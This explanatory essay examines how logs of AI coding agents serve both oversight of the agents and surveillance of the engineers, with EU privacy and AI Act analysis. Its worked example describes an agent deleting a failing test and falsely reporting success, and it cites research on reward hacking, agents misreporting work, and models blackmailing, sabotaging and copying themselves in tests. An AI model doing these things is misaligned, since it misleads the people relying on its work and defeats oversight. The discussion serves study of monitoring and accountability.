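# Monitoring AI systems and monitoring the people who build them

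## What is recorded when an AI system is monitored

Companies that build or use AI systems record what those systems do and search the records for faults, as engineers have long done with ordinary software. AI systems add further difficulties, because tests before release cannot reproduce the conditions of real use and the same input may produce different outputs on different days. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes these difficulties. It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system already in at least partial operation, but covers only the AI system itself and the components it directly interacts with.

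Even so, one of their six kinds of monitoring covers how people and the system interact. At work, a person usually gives the system its instructions, so a record of the exchange describes both. When that person is an engineer at a company that builds AI and uses the system all day, the company can use the same record to check the system or the engineer. That makes it hard to say where oversight of the system ends and surveillance of the engineer begins.

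System monitoring means recording and reviewing what an AI system does in order to judge or correct the system. Developer monitoring means recording and reviewing what an individual engineer or researcher does in order to judge, rank, discipline or investigate that person. The equipment and data may be identical, so the definitions distinguish the two by who or what is being judged. An AI company may have good reason to monitor some developers deliberately, because its staff have access to valuable models and could steal or sabotage them.

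The word "developer" causes confusion because policy documents often use it for a firm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, uses "frontier AI developers" to mean companies when it discusses how they might verify that their rivals had slowed down. A regulator that asks such a company for safety test results or incident reports is also monitoring the firm. Neither kind of monitoring need reveal what a particular engineer does. From here on, "developer" always means an individual who builds, trains or maintains AI systems, and "AI company" means the firm.

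### One session and two readers

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on instructions from a person, taking many steps on its own. (A program that only completes the line an engineer is typing does not count.) Suppose that an engineer has a failing test, a test being a short program that runs a piece of software and compares the outcome with the right answer. The engineer asks the agent to fix it. The agent makes one attempt, which does not work, then deletes the test and reports success. The log, meaning the stored record of the session, might look like this:

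| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Engineer's identity | t.brandt |
| Time | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 21:47 to 21:56 |
| Instruction | "The date test is failing. Please fix it." |
| Agent's actions | Ran the test (failed); edited the date code; ran the test (failed); deleted the test file |
| Result | Agent's final message: "Fixed. All tests pass." |

Brandt and the session are invented, but the behaviour is familiar. AI companies train coding agents partly by rewarding them when tests pass. Agents can therefore learn to make tests pass without writing code that works, which researchers call reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known methods. What Brandt's agent did fits two categories in *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent: deleting or relaxing a check in a test used for grading, and claiming that tests pass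 when the session contains no passing run.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. The developers in the sample had chosen to make their logs public, and the count includes only faults that they noticed and complained about, so it would miss a deleted test that nobody spotted. Such a deletion could do real harm if developers rely on the tests to check the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about supervising agents. Some of them, faced with more code than they could easily review, treated test results as a guarantee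 that the code was correct.

Suppose two people at the company open Brandt's log. The first, a safety reviewer, wants to know why the agent deleted the test. The reviewer reads the instruction, follows the actions in order, and sees that the agent deleted the test right after the second failed run and that its final message was false. The reviewer then looks for other sessions in which a test kept failing, whoever started them. If the agent keeps doing this, the company can change its training or stop it from deleting test files. The recorded time is useful because it shows which version of the agent was running, but Brandt's name adds very little.

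A manager sorts the same log by name to find out how many attempts Brandt needs to get a test fixed, compared with the rest of the team, and why Brandt was working at 9:50 p.m. The manager can't learn either from one session, but three months of sessions would show when Brandt starts and stops, which weekends Brandt works and which kinds of bug Brandt can't fix. If the manager doesn't care that the agent cheated, they will count the agent's failure as one more attempt that Brandt needed.

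*Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior engineer who gets fixes accepted after two or three requests to the agent, and a junior engineer who averages nine requests for the same class of bug, three of them aborted. The paper presents this as a typical scenario, not a measurement. It proposes using such differences for coaching but warns that retry rates and costs per developer could be misused for ranking or surveillance. The log format it proposes could also help find the stage at which tasks break down and decide which AI model should handle which task. According to the paper, gaps in the identity data hold up only the coaching. The format requires the time and status of every request, but the developer's identifier is optional.

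That supports the idea that a reviewer can usually, but not always, do without the name. Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of their episodes to a vague or incomplete instruction, and where agents had misreported their work, 48% of the causes assigned were "cannot determine". Perhaps Brandt had already told a colleague that the date test was obsolete. A reviewer who asks is still monitoring the system, as long as the answer is used to correct the agent. If the reviewer concludes that Brandt writes sloppy instructions and tells Brandt's manager, the reviewer is using the same log for a different purpose.

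*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used one set of logs to study both AI agents and the developers using them. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in. AI models gave each session a success score from 0 to 100 and classified the user's behaviour as expert nitpicker, vague requester, mind changer or other. This was not developer monitoring, because the study labelled sessions rather than people, removed personal details before release and aimed to build better agents. But an employer that had the same labels with names attached would only need to group them by person to monitor its developers.

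Anthropic searched its own researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It had various Claude models propose a next step at each of these moments. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the proposals with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model of April 2026 above the researcher 64% of the time. This counts as system monitoring because the company was judging its models, but the data also recorded moments when employees, whom the company could presumably identify, could have chosen better.

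### How much of the working day a log covers

Employers kept records of engineers' work before coding agents existed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million work events, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, that a commercial analytics platform gathered from 718 firms. These records mostly capture work an engineer has finished or scheduled. An agent's log also contains mistaken steps, retries and abandoned sessions. Hou and colleagues ran a prototype logging tool in one small deployment for 93 days and recorded 51 sessions and 6,775 requests to AI models, an average of more than 130 requests per session.

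The log also contains questions. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts). An engineer who would once have puzzled over the code alone or asked a colleague now leaves a written record of not understanding it. One Anthropic employee quoted by the company misses the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other and that Claude now does, such as helping to get a script to run.

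All this would matter less if agents did a small part of the work. At the leading companies they write most of the code:

- Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase, as of May 2026, to Claude. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) gives 75% as the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve, up from 50% the previous autumn.

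The two companies may not count in the same way, but AI is clearly writing more of their code, and some engineers now leave all of it to AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, and an OpenAI researcher who no longer writes any code. Agents are also doing more of this work in the wider industry. They started over 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

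For an engineer who works like this, a log of the agents is close to a full record of the working day. It leaves out meetings, reading and thinking, and an agent's running time is a poor measure of a person's hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. On 11 June 2026 the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once unattended. The times at which an engineer types instructions are a better measure of that person's hours, since somebody has to be at the keyboard.

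To protect privacy, Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to analyze the messages, so that no researcher had to read them, and reported aggregate results. However, to check a classifier that sorted users into developers and others, they took a small sample of employees and compared its labels with the job titles in OpenAI's personnel records. The classifier labelled over 90% of the engineers correctly. Such a check requires joining usage data to personnel data, at least for the sample.

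SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that leading AI companies monitor the agents their staff use, and that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions after five months.

### What can happen to a log afterwards

Besides logs, companies collect telemetry, which is usage data that software sends automatically to whoever runs or supplies it. It typically includes the number and length of sessions and the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Telemetry need not include anything the engineer wrote. On its own, it is of little use to a safety reviewer. Hou and colleagues point out that 10,000 tokens of input might be a successful rewrite, a loop of failed retries or a request that some policy blocked. Telemetry is much more useful to Brandt's manager, who mostly wanted names, times and counts. If a company deletes the text but keeps the telemetry,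 it protects what Brandt wrote, but the manager can still see when Brandt worked.

The identity field in a log identifies the person a session belongs to. Here it contains "t.brandt", but in a real product it might contain an email address or a scrambled code.

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. It is binding law in the European Union, though lawyers can dispute what "incompatible" means. If the AI company told its staff that it keeps logs to find faults in its agents, Brandt would cite this rule when the manager asks for access.

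Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. It often happens without anyone deciding on it. For example, a safety reviewer charts failed sessions by team. A team leader then asks for a version by person, to see who could use some training. In December the chart is still in the shared folder, and a manager may use it to write appraisals.

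A common precaution is pseudonymisation, which means replacing a name with a code that can be turned back into the name only with separately held information. For example, "t.brandt" becomes "D-4827", and another department keeps the key. A code is more useful to the reviewer than a blank because it shows which records belong to the same person. If five deleted tests are all logged under D-4827, the cause may be a setting on one machine, but if they are logged under five different codes, the agent is the more likely cause.

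The code D-4827 does not make Brandt anonymous. Re-identification means linking a coded or grouped record back to a named person, and the rest of the log often makes this easy. One participant in the NIST workshops asked whether reviewers could judge a system's reliability from its logs while preserving privacy, and Rao and colleagues list this problem among the barriers to monitoring. They cite a warning that even if an AI agent's identifier may reveal nothing about the user, timestamps and details of what the agent did could help an outsider work out who the user was. A colleague who knows that Brandt looks after the date code and tends to work late can tell from the one session above that D-4827 is Brandt, and can then read every other session filed under that identifier.

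## Arguments about where the boundary lies

Brandt, whose agent deleted a test and reported success, knows that the company keeps a log of the session but can't easily find out whether the company will use it to judge the agent or the engineer. That difference in use separates system monitoring from developer monitoring. A more usable line might depend on what the company records, why it records it, what happens to the developer as a result, or who can see the record. Much of the careful thinking about these four criteria comes from privacy law and philosophy and is older than coding agents.

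### What the company records

The simplest rule separates the two kinds of monitoring by whether the company is recording the agent or the engineer. Under this rule, the name, time and instruction in Brandt's log would count as records of Brandt, and the actions and final message as records of the agent. A cautious company would therefore keep only the last two rows.

The reviewer could then no longer tell whether the deletion was a fault, because the instruction would be gone. Brandt would not gain much either, because anyone who knew whose session it was could still infer how Brandt's evening went from two failed runs and a deleted file.

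Europe's data-protection authorities faced the same difficulty long before coding agents existed. EU law defined personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the authorities' joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, had to explain what "relating to" meant. Its *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) gives examples of information that is primarily about a thing but can also relate to a person. The value of a house is information about an object if it is used only to illustrate local prices, but it is personal data if it is used to determine the owner's tax. A garage's service record, which lists a car's mileage, faults and service dates, relates to the owner when the garage links it to them to send a bill, and to the mechanic who did the work when the garage uses it to assess the mechanic's productivity. The Working Party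 says information on how a machine functions can also relate to a person "where human intervention is required", a description that reasonably fits coding agents.

From such cases the Working Party drew a test with three elements:

- Content: the information is about the person.
- Purpose: somebody uses the data, or is likely to, in order to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence their behaviour.
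- Result: the use of the data is likely to affect the person's rights or interests, even if nobody intends it to.

Any one of these is enough. Brandt's log qualifies on content alone, since it contains Brandt's name and words. The agent's actions may also qualify. The Working Party treats a doctor's prescriptions as personal data about the doctor, even when the patients are anonymous. A few hundred agent sessions would similarly show an engineer's professional habits.

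Such a log is not necessarily developer monitoring. The Working Party was deciding when data-protection rules apply, and it deliberately took a broad view. SCL's *Tissue Samples and Graffiti* contrasts this with a narrower British reading, under which merely mentioning someone was not enough to make information personal data. The Working Party also pointed out that calling something personal data does not settle which rules apply or how strictly. A reviewer can therefore handle personal data about Brandt and still be monitoring the agent. The log's contents show that Brandt has an interest in it, but not what the company is doing with it.

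### Why the company records it

Purpose separates the reviewer from the manager, although both open the same file. Another of the Working Party's examples is the call log of an office telephone. A company can use the same entries to check the phone bill, to see what calls an employee makes or, if the cleaners have to phone in before they lock up, to check when they leave.

The trouble with purposes is that a company can announce one and act on another, have two at once, or change its purpose over time. The last of these is called function creep. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The system appears to be doing more of the same,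 but at some point it starts to do a different kind of thing. Because nobody noticed the change, nobody argued about it when they should have, and people who complain of function creep are asking to have that argument now.

When a company finds a new use for monitoring data, it should ask whether it is about to judge something different from before. Suppose a safety reviewer charts failed sessions by team, and a team leader then wants the chart by person. This adds only one column to the spreadsheet, but the chart used to compare how agents perform in different settings, and now it compares people. New uses are not wrong in themselves. A reviewer who uses old logs to choose between two AI models has also found a new purpose for them, but that change is much less serious because the reviewer is still judging AI systems.

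An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects to Koops and others treating function creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems are built so that their owners can add functions, which makes creep part of their normal operation. That seems right for a log that anyone can sort by name. If so, a company that states a purpose for its logs but leaves them open should expect other uses to follow.

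### What happens to the developer

The Working Party considered a taxi firm that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer, which improves the service and saves fuel. The firm has no plan to assess drivers, but the system also lets it see whether a driver is speeding, choosing a poor route or resting outside the car. The Working Party concluded that the data may relate to the drivers because its use could affect them, and that data-protection rules should apply. It is enough that the firm may treat one driver differently from another, even if the effect is small.

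A coding agent's log is very like the taxi data. Whatever the AI company intends, it could use the log to see when Brandt works and how often Brandt's sessions fail. A test based on effects has the great merit of not relying on promises. But by the same reasoning, almost any log with a recognisable user in it could affect that user, so nearly all monitoring of coding agents would count as developer monitoring. Such a broad test makes sense as a trigger for legal safeguards, which ought to apply before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't help Brandt find out which of the company's programmes are aimed at staff.

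Counting only effects that have occurred avoids this, but then nobody can classify a programme until someone has suffered from it. The relevant effects are those that reach an individual because of what that individual's records contain. If the reviewer stops all agents from deleting test files, Brandt's work changes, but so does everyone else's, and nobody has formed an opinion of Brandt. If Brandt gets a lower rating in December because of what the reviewer found, the company has used the log to judge Brandt, even if the reviewer never wanted that.

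### Who can see the record

It is easier to check who has access to a folder than to check a company's motives. Recent guidance on AI agents also treats access as important but gives little detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning so that "authorised parties" can reconstruct what it did. Brandt would want to know whether those parties include line managers.

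The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the answer matters. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular settings, which govern both what information people may gather there and how they may share it. In a medical example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a doctor seeking help with a diagnosis may tell another doctor a patient's symptoms or family history, but not the patient's name. A safety reviewer who asks a colleague about a deleted test is in much the same position.

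On this theory, privacy requires that information move appropriately, not that it stay secret. Information has to move for work to get done. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) lists five things that must be specified before judging a flow of information: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient, such as consent or confidentiality. For Brandt's log, these might be as follows.

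| Parameter | When the safety reviewer reads the log | When the manager reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Brandt | Brandt |
| Sender | Brandt, through the coding agent | The safety team |
| Recipient | Safety reviewer | Brandt's manager |
| Type of information | How the agent dealt with a failing test | How long Brandt took, and when Brandt was working |
| Transmission principle | Only for finding faults in the agent | None that Brandt agreed to or knows of |

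Four of the five differ, although the file is identical. This rules out a defence the manager might try, that the company already had the data and so nothing new has happened.

The theory also deals with the fourth row, where harmless information has become sensitive. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. The retailer Target, for example, inferred from shopping records which customers were pregnant. Businesses tend to assume that they may use whatever they infer from records they hold legitimately. Nissenbaum thinks it more reasonable to let the norms about pregnancy restrict the use of the shopping records. By that reasoning, if a company would not let a manager keep a diary of Brandt's evenings and weekends, it should not let the manager assemble one from timestamps. Much telemetry, however, consists of the crudest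 data, such as single mouse clicks, which the theory has more trouble with because they appear to mean nothing on their own and so no norm covers them.

A flow of information that breaks an established norm is suspect but may still be justified. Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting itself. In medicine, patients who fear that their doctor will pass on what they say may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of seeing a doctor. Engineers who expect a manager to read their questions to a coding agent might likewise ask fewer of them or switch to a tool that the company doesn't log, and the reviewer would then see less of what the agents do. If so, a company has a safety reason, as well as a fairness reason, to keep managers out of the logs.

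Contextual integrity works best where people agree on the norms, and there are hardly any yet for logs of coding agents. In such cases, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) by the legal scholar Diamantis, the theory prescribes finding an older practice that resembles the new one and asking whether the information moves as it did there. An AI company would say that an agent's log is like the history of code changes, which managers have always been able to read. Brandt would say that it is like thinking aloud at one's desk, or asking a colleague a stupid question. Both comparisons are plausible, and Diamantis predicts that in court this vagueness would favour companies, which have better lawyers and appear in more cases. A single engineer arguing with an employer is at a similar disadvantage. The theory also presumes in favour of established practice, so a company that has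 let managers read logs for five years may be able to present that as the norm.

Restricting access also has a simpler weakness. In a small team, the safety reviewer may also be Brandt's manager, who reads the log on Monday to fix the agent and on Friday to write Brandt's appraisal. Limiting who can read the log doesn't prevent the second use, because the recipient is the same. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, the use of the information, and is "increasingly persuaded" that it may be necessary. Monitoring at work is a good reason to add it. Restricting access makes a stated purpose more credible but can't replace it.

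### The case that there is no boundary

All four approaches treat AI systems and the people who build them as two separate things to monitor. One could argue that there is only one, a person working through a machine, and that neither can be understood separately.

The agent was wrong to delete the test file only because of the instruction Brandt gave it. Changing tests is a normal part of programming. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of the code changes that agents submit add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other changes. In an experiment with four coding agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, and were right to do so because the task asked for new tests. If Brandt had written "the date test is obsolete, get rid of it", deleting the file would have been correct.

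The instruction also helps cause the behaviour. *Truthgate* (2026) found that adding a one-sentence warning cut one model's cheating on tests by 64–95%. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes trials in which a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Some agents never gave in without pointing out the contradiction, while others gave in every time. If an agent always gives in, its error may have started with a false statement by the user. On this view, a reviewer assessing the agent also has to assess Brandt's side of the conversation.

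A company can retrain an agent but can't hold it to account, so a person has to answer for what it does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity in an organisation should have a designated human owner who is accountable for it. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a clear causal chain from the human who delegated a task to each action the agent took. A log that meets these requirements has to link an agent's actions to a person, so making it more useful for controlling agents also makes it more useful for monitoring staff.

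This is a strong argument that the two kinds of monitoring need much of the same data, but a weaker one that they are the same activity. The reviewer needs Brandt's words to know what the agent should have done, but does not evaluate them. If the wording was poor, the reviewer can ask whether a good agent would have noticed and checked before deleting anything. That question is still about the agent, and it matters because many other people will give the agent poor instructions.

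Responsibility does not require a permanent record of who did what either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation can assign accountability in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or whoever approves its use, so it doesn't have to find a single culprit afterwards. If the team that runs Brandt's coding agent also owns it, that team answers for the deleted test. Sometimes there is no single culprit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that tried to satisfy several people at once and produced results for which no one person could reasonably claim responsibility.

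A company sometimes needs a person's name, for instance after serious damage, but it can look the name up then without displaying it to everyone beforehand. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method for tracing a harmful agent through the logs of the company that supplies its AI model. The method recovers the session and account behind the agent without continuously exposing the user's identity. It was designed for agents on the internet rather than in offices, but it shows that tracing can wait until after an incident.

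### Insider risk from AI and from staff

The no-boundary argument starts from the person behind the agent, whereas a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, starts from the agent and treats it as a kind of employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that insider risk, as US government bodies define it, arises when someone with authorised access to something important takes an action that can damage national security. The definition does not require bad intentions, since an insider can do harm through carelessness or while believing that the act is right.

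The memorandum argues that AI models now fit both parts of the definition. The US military has put models on classified networks, and 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil. In experiments, models have resorted to blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they had done. The memorandum acknowledges that these tests were artificial and adversarial, and that they don't show models will behave this way in use. Still, it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, and it warns that existing programmes may miss it because most define an insider as a person. It recommends that the government adapt the measures it already applies to staff by testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the damage they can do.

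The memorandum concerns government agencies and their contractors. AI companies are in a similar position if their agents can change the code that trains the next model, and they too have good reason to monitor agents closely. The question is whether that reason has any bearing on monitoring engineers.

In the memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues first say that the *risk* is indistinguishable, then conclude that AI models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". Only the first statement follows from their argument. If an agent and an engineer could each leak a valuable model, an AI company has reason to record every access to that model, whoever or whatever makes it. It has no reason to treat the two alike in other respects, and Pistillo and colleagues don't suggest that it should. They propose applying methods used for people to machines, not the reverse.

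Carrying them back would be a mistake because the consequences are so different. A company can put an agent through thousands of staged temptations, read every step it takes, suspend it on a weak suspicion and retrain it. If the suspicion is wrong, the company has lost some computing time. If it suspends Brandt on the same evidence, Brandt may lose a job and a reputation, and later employers may hear about it. Brandt also has employment rights and a private life that extends into work. The Working Party noted in 2007 that the European Court of Human Rights includes professional activities in private life, partly because people form relationships with others through their work. Insider-risk programmes for human staff may well be justified, but the justification has to come from what people with that access could do and how much the monitoring would harm them, not from evidence that agents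 misbehave.

The definition of insider risk is awkward to apply to an engineering team because it includes harm done unwittingly. An engineer whose careless instruction leads an agent to damage something important could count as an insider risk. If a company adopted the definition without much thought, its list of agents' faults would also identify the engineers who had been careless.

### A working definition

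What the company records can't decide the matter. The other approaches each catch something that the rest miss, and a usable definition needs all of them. Recording and reviewing what an AI system does at work counts as system monitoring if it meets these conditions:

- The AI company keeps and reads the records in order to judge or correct the AI system.
- Only people who do that work can see records in which someone could recognise a developer. The developer's manager can't.
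- Nothing in the records affects an individual developer's appraisal, pay, discipline or job.

If the company uses the records to judge, rank, discipline or investigate individuals, it is monitoring developers, regardless of its policy. If managers could open the logs but never do, the company fails only the condition on access and is still monitoring the system. But it has no good way to prove that to its staff, and a manager could quickly start using the logs to judge individuals.

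By this definition, a team leader who wants the chart broken down by person is monitoring developers, even if the purpose is to offer training and everyone welcomes it. Monitoring developers isn't always wrong, but it needs its own justification, and the company should tell the developers about it.

Approval is one of the cases that remain unclear. If the agent had asked permission to delete the file and Brandt had clicked "allow", Brandt would have been part of the safeguard that failed. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording such approvals, as well as when people override or correct an agent. If most engineers click "allow" without reading, the company should redesign the request, but if only Brandt does, it is hard to report the finding without judging Brandt.

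A company might also close a whole team because its sessions with agents fail more often than those of other teams. Everyone on the team would lose their job, even though nobody had looked at any individual's record. Or the company might train its next agent on the logs, including engineers' corrections, and later find that it needs fewer engineers. Under the definition, this training counts as system monitoring, because its purpose is to improve the agent and no one has assessed Brandt. Brandt may reasonably feel that the most important thing, the effect on engineers' jobs, is missing from the definition.

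The hardest case is a security alert showing that something working under Brandt's account has copied a large part of a valuable model. The agent may have done it unprompted, Brandt may have told it to, or an outsider may have stolen Brandt's password. Until the reviewer has looked into all three possibilities, nobody can say whether the investigation concerns a system or a person. It becomes developer monitoring once the reviewer starts to gather evidence about Brandt, but in an emergency the reviewer may not notice the change.

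## How labour and data-protection law draws the line

Several laws treat system monitoring and developer monitoring differently, though no statute uses those terms. Under the EU's data-protection law, the rules depend largely on why a company uses a record. In Germany, employees' representatives have a say over any tool that could reveal staff behaviour to the employer, whatever its purpose. A new Californian law bans a few uses of automated decision systems, but its main safeguards apply only when a company relies on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An engineer like Brandt would therefore have far more protection in Hamburg than in San Francisco, even with the same coding agent and the same log.

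### Both kinds of monitoring in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Many are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or detecting cheating in exams. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An AI company that builds a tool for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

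Three articles require companies to monitor high-risk systems:

- Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can detect risks and trace how it worked.
- Article 26: the deployer must monitor the system in use and suspend it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.
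- Article 72: the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The EU AI Act lists AI used to monitor workers, including developers, among its high-risk uses. Point 4 of Annex III, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers AI systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. It also covers systems used to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission explains that AI used to judge workers may repeat old patterns of discrimination, and that monitoring their performance may undermine their privacy.

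If an AI company builds a tool that reads every engineer's sessions and scores each engineer, the Act in effect requires the company to monitor the tool too. The company would have to log what the tool does, appoint a competent person to oversee it, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. A listed system that profiles individuals, as this one does, is always high-risk. Other listed systems can avoid that label if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

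The Act also covers one form of function creep, in which someone changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Under Article 25, whoever makes that change takes on the provider's duties, even if nobody has altered the software. For example, the company might first use AI to find sessions in which agents had cheated, and a manager might later use the same tool to rate engineers.

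Two large gaps remain. Writing software is not on the Annex III list, so these articles don't oblige the company to log the agent that deleted Brandt's test, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models may give it other reasons to. Point 4 covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a manager who sorts the log by name in an ordinary spreadsheet.

The Act requires logs to identify people for one technology, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who checked the result. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and without names an inspector couldn't tell whether two people had done so.

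This resembles the problem of Brandt clicking "allow" when an agent asks to delete a file. If a person's check is part of the safeguard, a record of the safeguard will include that person. However, Article 12(3) doesn't permit an employer to rank the checkers by speed, and its minimum list doesn't apply to other high-risk systems. An AI company therefore can't cite it as the reason for putting engineers' names in a coding agent's logs.

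Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act has banned one kind of worker monitoring, the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or the way someone types. The ban would not cover software that inferred Brandt was angry from the wording of Brandt's instructions, but using that software to evaluate Brandt would still be a high-risk use.

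The Annex III duties don't apply yet, because EU legislators postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in an amending act that took effect on 27 July. The act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Its new timetable doesn't mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk also start in December 2027, so it can hardly have much effect on them before then.

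Systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An AI company could start scoring its engineers in November 2027 and have none of these duties until it redesigned the tool. The ban on inferring emotions has no such exemption.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For now, an engineer in Europe has to rely mostly on such national rules and on data-protection law.

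### Purpose and proportionality under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers the manager's spreadsheet as well as an AI tool. The company needs a legal ground to keep Brandt's log. If the log is used to find faults in agents, that ground would usually be the company's legitimate interest in having agents that work safely. Consent is a poor alternative, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer.

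The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows a company to use old data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The company must assess compatibility unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use. Article 6(4) lists five things to consider: how closely the purposes are connected, the setting in which the company collected the data and its relationship with the person, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

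A reviewer who uses last month's logs to choose between two AI models would pass this test easily, because the purposes are close and the choice doesn't affect Brandt. The manager would have much more trouble, because the company collected the logs to correct its agents, Brandt had little choice about using those agents, the logged times show Brandt's activity on evenings and weekends, and the result could be a worse appraisal. A court might still accept some uses, such as checking a specific complaint Brandt had made about the agent.

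A company can get around purpose limitation by stating more than one purpose at the start. If it tells engineers that it will use logs both to improve agents and to assess staff, a manager who uses them for assessment is not changing the purpose. The company must still show that it needs to monitor individuals and that the intrusion is proportionate. Regulators enforce these requirements. In December 2024, the French data-protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for what it considered excessive monitoring, which included software that took regular screenshots of employees' work and counted them as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a few minutes. The authority also objected that the company had not carried out a data protection impact assessment.

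Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The company must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. Where appropriate, it must also ask for the views of those affected or their representatives. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines give the systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that probably needs an assessment. Central logs of every coding session look very similar, even if only safety reviewers read them. An assessment would make the company record who will see the logs and why. That doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it lets anyone investigating later compare the record with what happened.

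Human rights law adds a duty to be open with workers about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work account and dismissed him for private use. The company had banned private use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read the messages themselves. Nor had they properly examined whether it had a good enough reason to monitor him or could have used a less intrusive method. The Court found that Romania had failed to protect his private life. By that standard, telling Brandt that "we log agent sessions for quality purposes" would be poor notice that Brandt's prompts might be quoted in an appraisal.

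### Coded logs after *EDPS v SRB*

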